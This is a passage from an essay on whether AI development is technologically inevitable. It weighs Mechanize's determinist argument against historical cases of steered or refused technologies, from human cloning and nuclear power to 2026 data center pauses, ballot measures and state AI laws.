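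In a faster example, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Dafoe suggests that AI breakthroughs generally come within a limited period like this, after enough computing power becomes available. Researchers understood the basic method for training neural networks long before computers were powerful enough to make it useful. Once computing is cheap enough for any graduate student to experiment, someone is likely to find whatever is still missing. That seems right, but people can still change when a breakthrough happens. Drago points out that OpenAI began as a nonprofit with wealthy donors who expected no return, and that Google published the research behind today's language models when keeping it secret might have been more profitable.

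### How much freedom a fixed order leaves

The historical tech tree that Asterisk describes has more than 1,550 technologies and over 1,700 connections between them, which gives some idea of how heavily inventions depend on one another. But prerequisites only determine the order of inventions along a branch, not which of two separate branches develops first.

Suppose there are two lines of invention with three steps each, and every step requires the one before it in the same line. If none of the six inventions depended on another, they could come in 720 orders. With the prerequisites, 20 orders are possible. The determinist can say that technology rules out 700 orders, and the constructivist can say that people still have 20 to choose from.

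People still have some freedom over the order in which inventions arrive, and using it can save lives. Dafoe notes that somebody could in principle have invented the seatbelt before the car, because a seatbelt doesn't depend on the engine. Differential technological development means deliberately speeding up protective inventions so that they arrive before dangerous ones. Drago gives the example of computer security, where better attacks don't have to come before better defenses.

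Dafoe likes the idea but thinks it is hard to carry out. Someone has to identify two paths that would both work, which is difficult because companies are already looking for the next workable step and would pay well to know it. They then have to predict where each path leads, including all the later inventions that would grow out of it. And if the market was going to supply the safer technology anyway, the effort makes it arrive only slightly sooner.

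### Societies that had no contact

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec and Spanish societies had been developing separately for over 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, streets laid out in grids, currency, monarchs, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues are right that anyone who thinks the history of technology is mostly accidental has to explain these similarities.

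They also correctly list the wheel among the things that distant civilizations developed independently. But as Drago says, people in ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys and apparently never on carts. The Maya built a straight raised road more than sixty miles long and had no wheeled vehicles to use on it. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals that could pull a cart. Drago replies that people can push carts and wheelbarrows themselves.

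A determinist can answer that the Maya had no horses or oxen, so they had a different problem from the Spanish and a different solution was efficient. That may be correct, but if every difference between societies counts as a difference in the problem, no evidence could count against the claim that each problem has one efficient solution. Drago makes a similar complaint about how Barnett and colleagues explain why people have held back some technologies, such as human cloning. Barnett and colleagues say that these technologies didn't offer a large enough advantage soon enough, but nobody can test that unless someone says in advance how large an advantage is enough.

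In *No True Scotland*, Maas, who writes about the history of technology and AI, objects to another way of protecting the theory, which is to say that a society with unusual technology wasn't a real technological civilization. Cahokia, for example, was a complex, hierarchical society in North America that had no writing. If a determinist excludes it for lacking writing, the finding that all civilizations write is circular.

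The record is also selective. Maas mentions wooden towers, probably 400 to 700 feet tall, that the Kushan Empire built in the second century near what is now Peshawar, Pakistan. They were taller than almost anything in Rome at the time, but lightning repeatedly set them on fire and nothing is left of them, while Roman stone is still standing. People who list the technologies that different societies shared will therefore tend to list things made of stone and metal, and may miss ways of life that depended on wood, rope or memory.

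Conquest and trade also distort the record. The number zero reached Europe from India through the Arab world, so Spain's use of it doesn't count as a separate invention. If one society has guns and conquers nine others, a later visitor will find guns in all ten. That is good evidence that guns are useful in war, but not that the other nine would have invented them. The number of independent cases can be very small. Asterisk counts three or four independent inventions of writing, which is enough to suggest that writing wasn't a fluke but hardly enough to establish a law.

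One could argue that none of this matters for AI because premodern societies were too different from ours, and Heilbroner came to think something similar. In a later essay that Maas quotes, he described capitalism as an "economic force field" that gives technical change a direction, and he considered earlier change more contingent. The historian Peter Perdue replied that premodern farming societies were far from static. Even if Heilbroner is right, his distinction doesn't help Mechanize much, because it would also make the Aztecs and the Spain of 1519 poor evidence for determinism.

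Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, reviews research on innovation and takes a position between the two camps. He borrows a thought experiment from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who asked whether evolution would take the same course if we could rewind it and let it run again. Gould thought it wouldn't, but Barnett and colleagues use evolution to argue the opposite, since vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved very similar eyes. If inventions come from combining existing technologies, the 1,550 entries in Asterisk's tree would make about 1.2 million pairs, most of which inventors can't have explored. A technology that gets an early lead also tends to attract more research, which extends its lead.

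But most of those pairs are probably useless, and human inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead. Clancy concludes that people can greatly influence the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major kinds would probably appear sooner or later. This is a judgment, but it fits the cases of aluminum and the hourglass better than either extreme.

### How the bicycle got its shape

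The constructivists' favorite example is the bicycle. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used it in a 1984 article, "The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts," to show that people settled on a design that now looks obvious only after arguing over it.

A penny-farthing's pedals are attached directly to its huge front wheel, so each turn of the pedals turns the wheel once. A 54-inch wheel carries the rider about 14 feet per turn, twice as far as a 27-inch wheel would. The rider sits high above the wheel and can easily pitch over the handlebars. Athletic young men enjoyed showing that they could handle this, but many women and older men found the machine dangerous or, in a long skirt, nearly impossible to ride. Pinch and Bijker say that it was in effect a different machine for these groups. They call this interpretative flexibility, meaning that groups can disagree about what a technology is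 and what is wrong with it.

Manufacturers tried many remedies, including tricycles and high-wheelers with the small wheel in front. John Dunlop introduced the inflatable tire in 1888 to reduce vibration. Sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration and thought the tires looked ridiculous, but they accepted them as a way to go faster after riders who used them started winning races. By the late 1890s the dispute had ended in favor of the low "safety bicycle," which had two wheels of similar size and a chain to the back one. Pinch and Bijker call the end of such a dispute "closure."

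Their account is a good argument against the idea that each problem has one efficient solution, because cyclists disagreed about what the problem was. In 1880, a racer would have called the penny-farthing efficient, while someone concerned about safety would have said that it didn't work.

The bicycle's history is weaker evidence that the bicycle could have ended up looking very different. Once manufacturers had good chains, they could gear a 27-inch wheel to turn twice for each turn of the pedals, so it covered the same 14 feet as a high wheel while keeping the rider close to the ground. After that, the high wheel offered little besides the thrill. Even if women had had no influence on the market, the safety bicycle would probably still have won, though a few years later. The cycling historian Nick Clayton has also disputed parts of Pinch and Bijker's history.

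### How machine tools lost their machinists

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble describes two methods that American engineers developed after the Second World War for automating machine tools, such as the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts.

In record-playback, a skilled machinist made one part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape so that it could repeat them. In numerical control, programmers in an office described the part in numbers and the machine followed their instructions, so in theory the factory no longer needed the machinist's skill. Numerical control won and record-playback almost disappeared.

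Noble argues that numerically controlled machine tools weren't adopted just because they were better. The US Air Force paid for their development at MIT and then bought them for its contractors. Managers also liked them because they moved control over the work from unionized machinists to the office, but factories still needed skilled people beside the machines to notice worn tools and faulty programs. The early systems were also too complicated and expensive for small workshops.

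A determinist can argue that the Air Force had good technical reasons to choose numerical control over record-playback. It needed aircraft parts with complicated curves that even an excellent machinist would struggle to cut by hand, and a recording can't be better than the machinist's own work. This probably explains why aircraft factories adopted numerical control, but it explains less well why record-playback failed in shops that made simple parts.

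Those engineers faced much the same choice that Barnett and colleagues describe for AI, between a machine that extends a worker's skill and one that replaces it. Industry adopted the machine meant to replace the worker, as Barnett and colleagues would predict. But if Noble is right, this happened partly because a rich customer paid for it and managers wanted control, and a different customer might have paid for something else. We can't test that, and a single case can't show how often such preferences decide the outcome.

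Even when an invention is inevitable, its design, ownership and use can remain open. The telephone would have arrived in the 1870s with or without Bell, but in the United States a private company came to run most of the network, while in Britain the Post Office took over nearly all of it in 1912. Likewise, software that ranks emergency patients may have been inevitable once hospitals had electronic records and cheap computing. But hospitals and vendors are still deciding whether a nurse can see why the software ranked a patient where it did and move that patient up twenty places.

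### Detail and long-run pattern

Smith reports that historians who closely study the origins of technologies mostly side with the constructivists. Dafoe began graduate school at Cornell, a center of this research, wanting to explain long-run trends. People there told him that technological determinism was a straw man that nobody serious believed. In a 2015 article, he argued that scholars used the term mainly to dismiss certain claims, and he sorted those claims into types. He discussed several of these types in his interview with 80,000 Hours.

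| Type of claim | Example | What it implies about steering |
|---|---|---|
| Technological politics: people build political aims into technology | Paris's long, straight boulevards helped cavalry reach rioters | Those who build can steer, often at others' expense |
| Technological momentum: large systems become hard to change | Spread-out American cities depend on cars | People can steer early on |
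| Unintended consequences: new technologies keep having effects that nobody foresaw | Societies take years to understand a new technology and adapt | Nobody is steering, but no hidden logic is either |
| Long-run patterns: technology moves in one direction over centuries | Transport gets faster, materials get stronger | Efforts to steer may meet steady resistance |

The column on steering, which does not come from Dafoe, shows why a single yes or no answer on determinism is unhelpful. With the Paris boulevards, for example, the authorities successfully controlled the technology, but their control did not help the rioters.

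Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions depend on how closely they look. Those who study engineers' letters and meetings find people arguing and making choices, and tend to become constructivists, while those who compare whole centuries find trends that no one seems to have chosen, and tend toward determinism. *Dilemmas of Determinism* offers a similar explanation for why historians and philosophers have disagreed about technology.

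Dafoe compares the dispute to an imaginary science of waves. Some researchers have shown that wind makes ripples, and others have shown that thrown rocks do. Then someone reports that the water is always highest when the Moon is overhead, but can't explain how the Moon would cause this. The others would be wrong to dismiss the report, because the tide is real even though nobody can find it by studying ripples. Likewise, choice can explain the details of a technology while something else explains the trend over centuries. Dafoe suggests that economic and military competition explains the trend.

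This account persuasively explains why the two camps disagree, but it doesn't show that long-run patterns are beyond anyone's control. One of Dafoe's examples is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It has held well for decades, partly because chip companies used it as a target in their planning. The trend therefore depended partly on people's plans, unlike the tides.

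Whether a difference is a detail also depends on who is looking. Dafoe retells Hughes's story of British electricity, in which small local power stations suited British ideas of local democracy but became too expensive, and a national grid replaced them. Dafoe puts the change around the Second World War, although Parliament had already passed the law creating the grid in 1926. On a chart covering a thousand years, Britain and other countries would appear to adopt large power grids at the same moment, but people in British towns had local control for about forty years. Similarly, Barnett and colleagues admit that people may be able to delay full automation but treat the delay as unimportant. If full automation came in 2080 instead of 2040, most people now starting work could have a whole career first.

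### Whether people could get better at steering

Determinists draw their evidence from the past, when humanity as a whole had almost no means of making decisions. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objects that this could change. He grants that humanity isn't well coordinated now, but argues that it has become more able to act deliberately and that a civilization that did so could choose which technologies to develop. *The Choice Transition*, an essay he recommends, describes a hypothetical point when "deliberate steering" gains enough influence to shape later forces, and perhaps keeps that influence permanently.

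Kulveit's objection weakens Mechanize's argument. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that runs downhill and can't choose its valley, but people, unlike streams, can learn from experience. But if humanity needs a century or two to coordinate well enough to choose its course, and companies automate most jobs within a few decades, that ability will come too late to affect the decision to automate, and nobody has shown that it will come quickly.

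AI might speed it up. Dafoe describes Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a language model that reads people's opinions on a political question and drafts a statement they can all accept. According to the company's researchers, people agreed with its drafts more than with those of human mediators. Agreeing on a statement is much easier than keeping an agreement that costs money, so this is modest evidence that AI would help societies steer technology.

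People who think a technology is unavoidable are unlikely to try to steer it. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have started to examine how people come to believe this. Dafoe worries about the opposite mistake, that reformers with a naive view of their power will put their effort where the system will counteract it. Which mistake is worse presumably depends on how much control people have.

### The Collingridge dilemma

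People who can control a technology still have to know when to do so. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Suppose a hospital started using a tool to rank patients a month ago. It could go back to ranking them by hand tomorrow, but it does not know that the tool ranks elderly patients with infections too low. A study reveals the problem ten years later. By then the hospital has rebuilt its records around the tool, insurers ask for its scores, and the nurses who used to rank patients by hand have retired. The hospital now has an excellent reason to drop the tool, but doing so would be very hard.

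This is a serious problem for the premise that those who decide could decide otherwise, at least in the strong sense the assurance depends on. Early on, the hospital's board doesn't know what it is declining. By the time it knows, declining may do so much damage that it is barely an option.

The dilemma describes a tendency, with many exceptions. For example, people could have predicted that passengers in fast vehicles would need seat belts. The cost of change also rises much faster for some technologies than for others. A company can change a software setting overnight, while a city that has spread out around its highways may need generations to change. Late change is expensive but still possible, so whether it happens depends on how bad the effects are and who pays.

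Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem, because forecasts of this kind fail too often. He recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct, watching closely for mistakes, and keeping alternatives available. A hospital could try the tool on one ward, sign a one-year contract, and have nurses rank patients by hand one day a month so they keep the skill. Dafoe similarly advises asking, before making a large investment, whether it will make another path harder to choose later.

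All of this costs money every year, even when nothing goes wrong. The hospital across town has signed a discounted ten-year contract and stopped training nurses to rank by hand, so its costs will be lower until it needs nurses with that skill.

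## Technologies that societies refused, delayed or redirected

People have given up, postponed or restricted many technologies that they knew how to build. This is the best historical support for the assurance that people control the course of technology. Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that she thinks people have slowed down out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and a vaccine against strep A. Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022), published in Verfassungsblog, adds many more, including atomic aircraft and weather weapons.

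Barnett and colleagues, the determinists from Mechanize, propose a rule to explain such cases. Societies can easily restrict a technology if a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. If a technology quickly gives its adopters an overwhelming economic or military advantage, attempts to prevent it will fail, though people may delay it or regulate its use. Barnett and colleagues think AI offers such an advantage.

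If they are right, past refusals say little about AI, because people only refused what they could easily do without.

### Refusals that lasted

In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. They needed 277 attempts to get one lamb, but someone could now try the same with human cells, and some commentators thought this was bound to happen. Karpf recounts in *The myth of technological inevitability* that between 1997 and 2002 WIRED routinely presented human cloning as the future. Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in the magazine that fear of clones was a form of racism.

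Japan made human reproductive cloning a crime in 2000, and Britain did so in 2001. The United States never passed a federal ban, but it withheld federal money, and several states passed bans. Nearly 30 years after Dolly the sheep, nobody has shown that a cloned human exists, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Societies have given up little by refusing, since infertile couples have other treatments and the first cloned babies would probably have had serious defects. Grace notes that countries avoided cloning without explicitly coordinating. Most disliked the idea anyway, so they didn't need to trust one another.

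Congress stopped the American supersonic airliner by cutting off its funding. President Kennedy had announced the program in 1963, and Boeing won the contract with a design that would fly at about 1,800 miles an hour. People on the ground hear a boom all along the path of such an aircraft. In 1964 the government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of the residents said they couldn't live with the noise. Environmentalists also feared damage to the atmosphere, and economists doubted that the plane would pay for itself. In March 1971, after the government had spent roughly $1 billion, the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding, and Boeing did not continue the project on its own.

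Britain and France built Concorde, but airlines flew only 14 of them, and the last one retired in 2003. Americans therefore gave up little besides some faster trips and the jobs at Boeing. Regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, but President Trump ordered them to lift the ban in 2025, so the refusal may prove to be a long delay.

The United States slowed nuclear power, at great expense, but didn't give it up. Reactors still supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity. From around 1970, lawsuits, local opposition and stricter safety rules made new plants slower and more expensive to build, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 strengthened the opposition. Utilities canceled more than 100 planned reactors. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on case studies by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger, estimates that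 safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity use also discouraged utilities from building.

When utilities stopped building nuclear plants, they also stopped learning how to build them cheaply, and the high cost became another reason not to build. In the early years, each doubling of total nuclear capacity had lowered the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. If that fraction had been 10 percent, going from 10 plants to 80 would have cut the cost by 27 percent.

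Estimates of the losses from this caution are rough. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts them at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year in the countries that resisted nuclear power. On its other page, the group says that replacing coal with nuclear power could save the US alone tens of billions of dollars a year. The deaths come mostly from air pollution, which few people connect with a decision not to build a nuclear plant. Some of the refusal has also been reversed. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for its data centers from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island so that the owner would restart it.

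### A pause, a broken treaty and a doubtful ban

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that bacteria with new genes might escape and cause disease. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the risk. They ruled out the most dangerous experiments for the time being. The National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into binding rules for the research it funded, then relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

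The pause lasted about seven months and set research back very little. By 1978, scientists had bacteria making human insulin. Biologists changed how they did the research but never tried to abandon it, so Asilomar is weak evidence that a field would give up its most promising method. It is better evidence that scientists can act together early, when they are few and most depend on the same funders.

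Biological weapons are a harder case. President Nixon ended the American program in 1969. The United States already had nuclear weapons, germs were unreliable in battle, and a cheap way to kill large numbers of people would mostly have helped poorer countries. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons but has no inspection system.

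The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program. The program grew to employ tens of thousands of people, many in a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments grasped the size of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program existed in 1992.

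For nearly two decades, then, the treaty failed to restrain the Soviet Union, and the countries it did restrain had already decided to stop. It did force the Soviet Union to hide its weapons, and a government can't easily threaten anyone with a weapon it denies having. AI Impacts cites the Soviet program as the best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider wrong.

Japan is often cited as a society that abandoned a powerful weapon, the gun. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using locally made guns in large numbers. The American writer Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan's rulers then deliberately went back to the sword. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, restricted gunmaking and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay lists these restrictions as a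 250-year ban on firearms.

Historians of the period doubt that Japan banned guns. Lords kept guns in their castles, and the historian David Howell has described how farmers owned many, with official permission, to protect their crops from boar and deer. The shoguns had little use for better guns, because Japan fought almost no wars after 1638. But they were buying and making modern weapons within a few years of the arrival of American warships in 1853. The Japanese seem to have kept their guns but stopped improving them until someone threatened them with better ones.

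### Attempts that failed

Britain already forbade skilled workers to emigrate when it began banning the export of textile machinery in the 1770s. The penalties were heavy, but a mechanic could carry a machine's design in his head. Samuel Slater, who had managed work at an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 and had cotton-spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Others smuggled parts and drawings to Europe. Parliament let workers emigrate freely from 1824 and lifted the last of the export ban in 1843. The laws probably slowed Britain's competitors by some years, but they also kept British machine makers from selling abroad.

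In the 1990s, the United States tried to stop strong encryption from spreading. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and the government feared that criminals and foreign states would use it to hide. Exporters of strong encryption needed a license, as if they were selling weapons. For most software sold abroad, the limit was a key of 40 bits, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995, a French researcher needed only eight days to find a key by having ordinary computers try the possible values.

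The government also promoted the Clipper Chip, a device for encrypting phone calls to which officials would hold spare keys, but almost nobody wanted one. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free encryption program, which spread around the world on the internet. The government investigated him for three years and never charged him, although Barnett and colleagues say that it prosecuted developers. Zimmermann's supporters printed the program as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan. The government dropped most of its export limits in 2000.

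Although the government's limits failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners, they made some people less safe for about 20 years. In 2015, researchers discovered that an attacker could trick many websites into using the weak encryption that American companies had built for export in the 1990s.

### Sorting the cases

The table applies Barnett and colleagues' rule to these cases. The judgments about substitutes and advantages are debatable.

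| Case | Good substitute? | Large, quick advantage? | What happened | Fits the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Partly (fertility treatment) | No | No confirmed birth | Yes |
| American supersonic airliner | Yes (ordinary jets) | No | Congress stopped it | Yes |
| American nuclear power | Yes (coal and gas) | No | Few new orders after the 1970s | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Yes | Short pause, then safety rules | Yes |
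| Biological weapons, US | Yes (nuclear weapons) | Doubtful | Program ended | Yes |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | Yes (nuclear weapons) | Doubtful | Secret program grew | No |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | No | Not in peacetime | Strict control, little improvement | Unclear |
| British machinery | No | Yes | Machines spread anyway | Yes |
| Strong encryption | No | Yes | Programs spread anyway | Yes |

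Seven of the nine cases fit, but two of them are weak evidence. Coal counts as a good substitute for nuclear power only if we ignore the deaths coal causes. Recombinant DNA fits only because scientists never tried to stop it for good, so nobody found out whether a longer ban would have failed.

The Soviet biological weapons program is an exception to the claim that people can easily restrict a technology when they have a substitute. The Soviet Union built these weapons even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads, apparently in part because its leaders assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Governments may pursue a technology that isn't useful because they believe it is, or because they fear that a rival believes so.

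### Whether the rule could be wrong

A technology that people refused even though it promised them a quick and enormous gain would refute the rule's claim about overwhelming advantages. AI Impacts has looked for such cases, and the closest is human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates that these trials could have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner, saving many thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several on the basis of ordinary trials.

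A determinist could reply that Pfizer had little reason to push for a challenge trial, because it would not have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month earlier. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation. But governments would have gained a great deal, since their citizens were dying and their economies were partly closed. A determinist could also reply that the gain was uncertain, but so are the gains from most new technologies.

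The determinist can also say that a month's delay isn't a refusal, which makes the rule much harder to test. If every refusal that ends was only a delay, and every refusal that continues just hasn't ended yet, no case could count against the rule. Barnett and colleagues treat human cloning this way when they say that one generation is too short a time to tell us much.

Nuclear weapons, which they call a better test than nuclear power, raise a similar problem. Maas notes that countries considered or started 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs, and that most of these ended without a weapon. A determinist can answer that many of these countries had a nuclear-armed ally as a substitute. South Africa had no such ally, and around 1990 it took apart six finished bombs. The determinist can answer that the country's enemies had become less threatening, so the bombs no longer gave it much advantage.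 Each answer is plausible, but someone who gives such answers only after learning what happened can explain any outcome.

Drago complains that Barnett and colleagues don't say how large an advantage must be. They could fix this by naming a size and a deadline in advance. For example, they might predict that no country able to use a technology will go without it for 20 years if it would raise national income by 5 percent within ten years. Geoengineering might one day test a prediction like this. AI Impacts estimates that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight could prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of damage from global warming a year by mid-century, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Scientists and environmental groups have so far blocked even small experiments. If warming gets much worse and governments still refuse, that would be evidence against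 the rule, although its defenders could then argue that cutting emissions had been a substitute.

Some technologies listed as examples of restraint may have been passed over for practical reasons. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early 1900s because buyers saw gasoline cars as more masculine, but electric cars had heavy batteries and couldn't go far. He also mentions the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States didn't build it, but it had no obvious use.

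On the other hand, Maas is right that failures of restraint are easier to notice than successes. The atomic bomb is famous, but few people hear about a weapon that a committee quietly rejected. People may also assume afterward that a rejected technology would never have worked. Grace adds that people often pass up useful technologies without anyone opposing them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria. Bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mold into a drug until 1939. If economic forces made every valuable invention happen promptly, somebody would have tried sooner.

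The rule is best treated as a tendency. People find it easier to refuse things they don't need, and in most successful refusals the people who refused gave up little, even when society lost a lot. This suggests that stopping AI altogether would be hard. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Maas finds that several features that helped people hold back other technologies are missing or weaker in AI, such as a long period of development without products to sell and a single institution in charge. He also found public aversion missing or weaker, but he was writing a few months before ChatGPT came out, and aversion has since become common.

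### Phones in schools

In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, Eisikovits (2024) disputes the idea that people must adopt AI or fall behind. He notes that AI companies profit when customers believe this. He also thought that AI had not yet made firms significantly more productive, which was easier to say in 2024 than it is now. His main historical example is the smartphone. For about 15 years, Americans treated phones and social media as a fact of life, including for children. Then evidence of harm to teenagers' mental health began to appear, and school districts started banning phones. Friedler and Turner Lee (2025) report in *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It’s Time to Ban Generative AI* that such bans had become a top priority for many districts by the fall of 2025.

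The phone bans show that people can reverse a habit that once seemed permanent. But the bans apply only at school, for a few hours a day. Phone makers kept improving their phones every year and selling them to the same teenagers. Barnett and colleagues could accept all of this, because they acknowledge that societies can regulate how people use a technology.

Some people want only to refuse a particular use of a technology. A teacher who wants her students to stop using their phones in class doesn't need Apple to stop making phones, and a nurse who wants a ranking tool out of her emergency department doesn't need anyone to stop training frontier models. Other critics do want that training to stop, and a ban on AI in classrooms or emergency departments would give them very little of what they want.

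Many people who oppose AI want to delay or prevent a particular project. Congress did this to Boeing's supersonic airliner, and American towns are now doing it to data centers.

### Data centers and the Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center that wanted to connect to the state's power grid. Approvals would stop until the audits were complete (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Abbott, a Republican, had previously welcomed the industry. Companies had asked to connect projects that would use an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), about five times as much power as Texas has ever used at once.

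Halting 474 gigawatts of requests was far less drastic than it sounds, because many of those projects will never be built. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that when the grid operator, ERCOT, sorted the requests in September, it put 204 projects totaling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects totaling 302.2 gigawatts from its first group study. The state's top utility regulator had said in June that much of the requested demand wouldn't come to Texas.

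There were two pauses, one on new grid connections and one on permits. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes how Abbott extended his order on September 21, telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until ERCOT had finished its audit. The agency resumed issuing permits on November 16, although the full findings weren't due until December 10. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon had an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data center. But a permit doesn't give a data center a grid connection, and as of November 28 there was no public sign that the pause on new connections had ended.

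Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that policy experts already doubted in August that the audits would do much to curb growth, while industry leaders praised them. Companies with serious projects may be glad to see speculative ones removed from the queue. The more lasting change may come from a standard contract that Texas regulators have proposed, under which data centers and other large users would pay the full cost of the equipment that connects them to the grid. If regulators adopt it, public anger over electricity bills will have changed the terms on which companies build, but not stopped them from building.

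### Votes against data centers

Voters went further on November 3, favoring new limits or requirements on data centers in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 44 successes among 47 measures in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, written for an outlet that campaigns against the industry. The counts differ because people disagree about which measures to include, but the industry lost nearly every vote in both. Some of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70 percent of the vote, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026).

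Some limits on data centers are severe. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that places a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, unless voters reverse it. Several milder limits apply only above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts, or last only 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval.

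Barnett and colleagues' rule implies that local refusals like these should be easy, because a company can usually build in another town instead. Suppose a company plans ten data centers of equal size and voters block four of them. If it finds four other sites within a year, the votes will have kept data centers out of four towns and delayed some of the company's computing power by up to a year. If it finds only two, it will have a fifth less computing power than it planned, and it may have to train smaller models or serve fewer customers. Local votes could then affect AI development, even though nobody voted on it.

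It is too early to know which outcome is more likely. Voters who wanted to punish the industry may have made part of it richer. The National Law Review sees no drop in demand for data centers, and points out that limits on new ones protect existing ones from competition, so their owners may be able to charge higher rents.

Since much of the opposition is environmental, a town that rejected a data center because of its water use might well accept one that needs less water, whatever the AI inside it does.

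### State laws and the midterm elections

Laws aimed at AI itself reflect doubt about AI more directly. Several states have passed them, including Illinois with SB 315 and New York with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York law requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophic harm and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. New York's legislature passed the original bill in June 2025, so this year's backlash can't have caused it.

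AI companies and investors have nevertheless treated such laws as a threat. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes political groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June after one of these groups, Leading the Future, spent $8 million against him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, which favors stricter rules and gets some of its money from Anthropic, spent $15 million supporting him.

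The money did not clearly win the general election for either side. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. It also spent more than $2 million on ads for Florida's new governor, Byron Donalds, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. After the Bores race, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation when the company's employees objected.

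Democrats who campaigned against data centers won some surprising victories. Gina Hinojosa beat Abbott in Texas after promising to pause all data center projects until lawmakers passed stricter rules, and the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for pauses. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that even a Republican lobbyist for technology companies thought the issue had hurt her party, and that its message about beating China "did not resonate." Ruddock cautions that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race, and voters this year were also angry about prices and corruption, so Democrats might have won most of the same races without mentioning data centers.

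The winners also have to turn their promises into law. Hinojosa takes office in January, and Texas could approve more projects before then. In Washington, a bill to regulate AI needs 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has said he will never stifle AI. A minority of senators can therefore block it, and Leading the Future may need only a few friendly senators to get what it wants.

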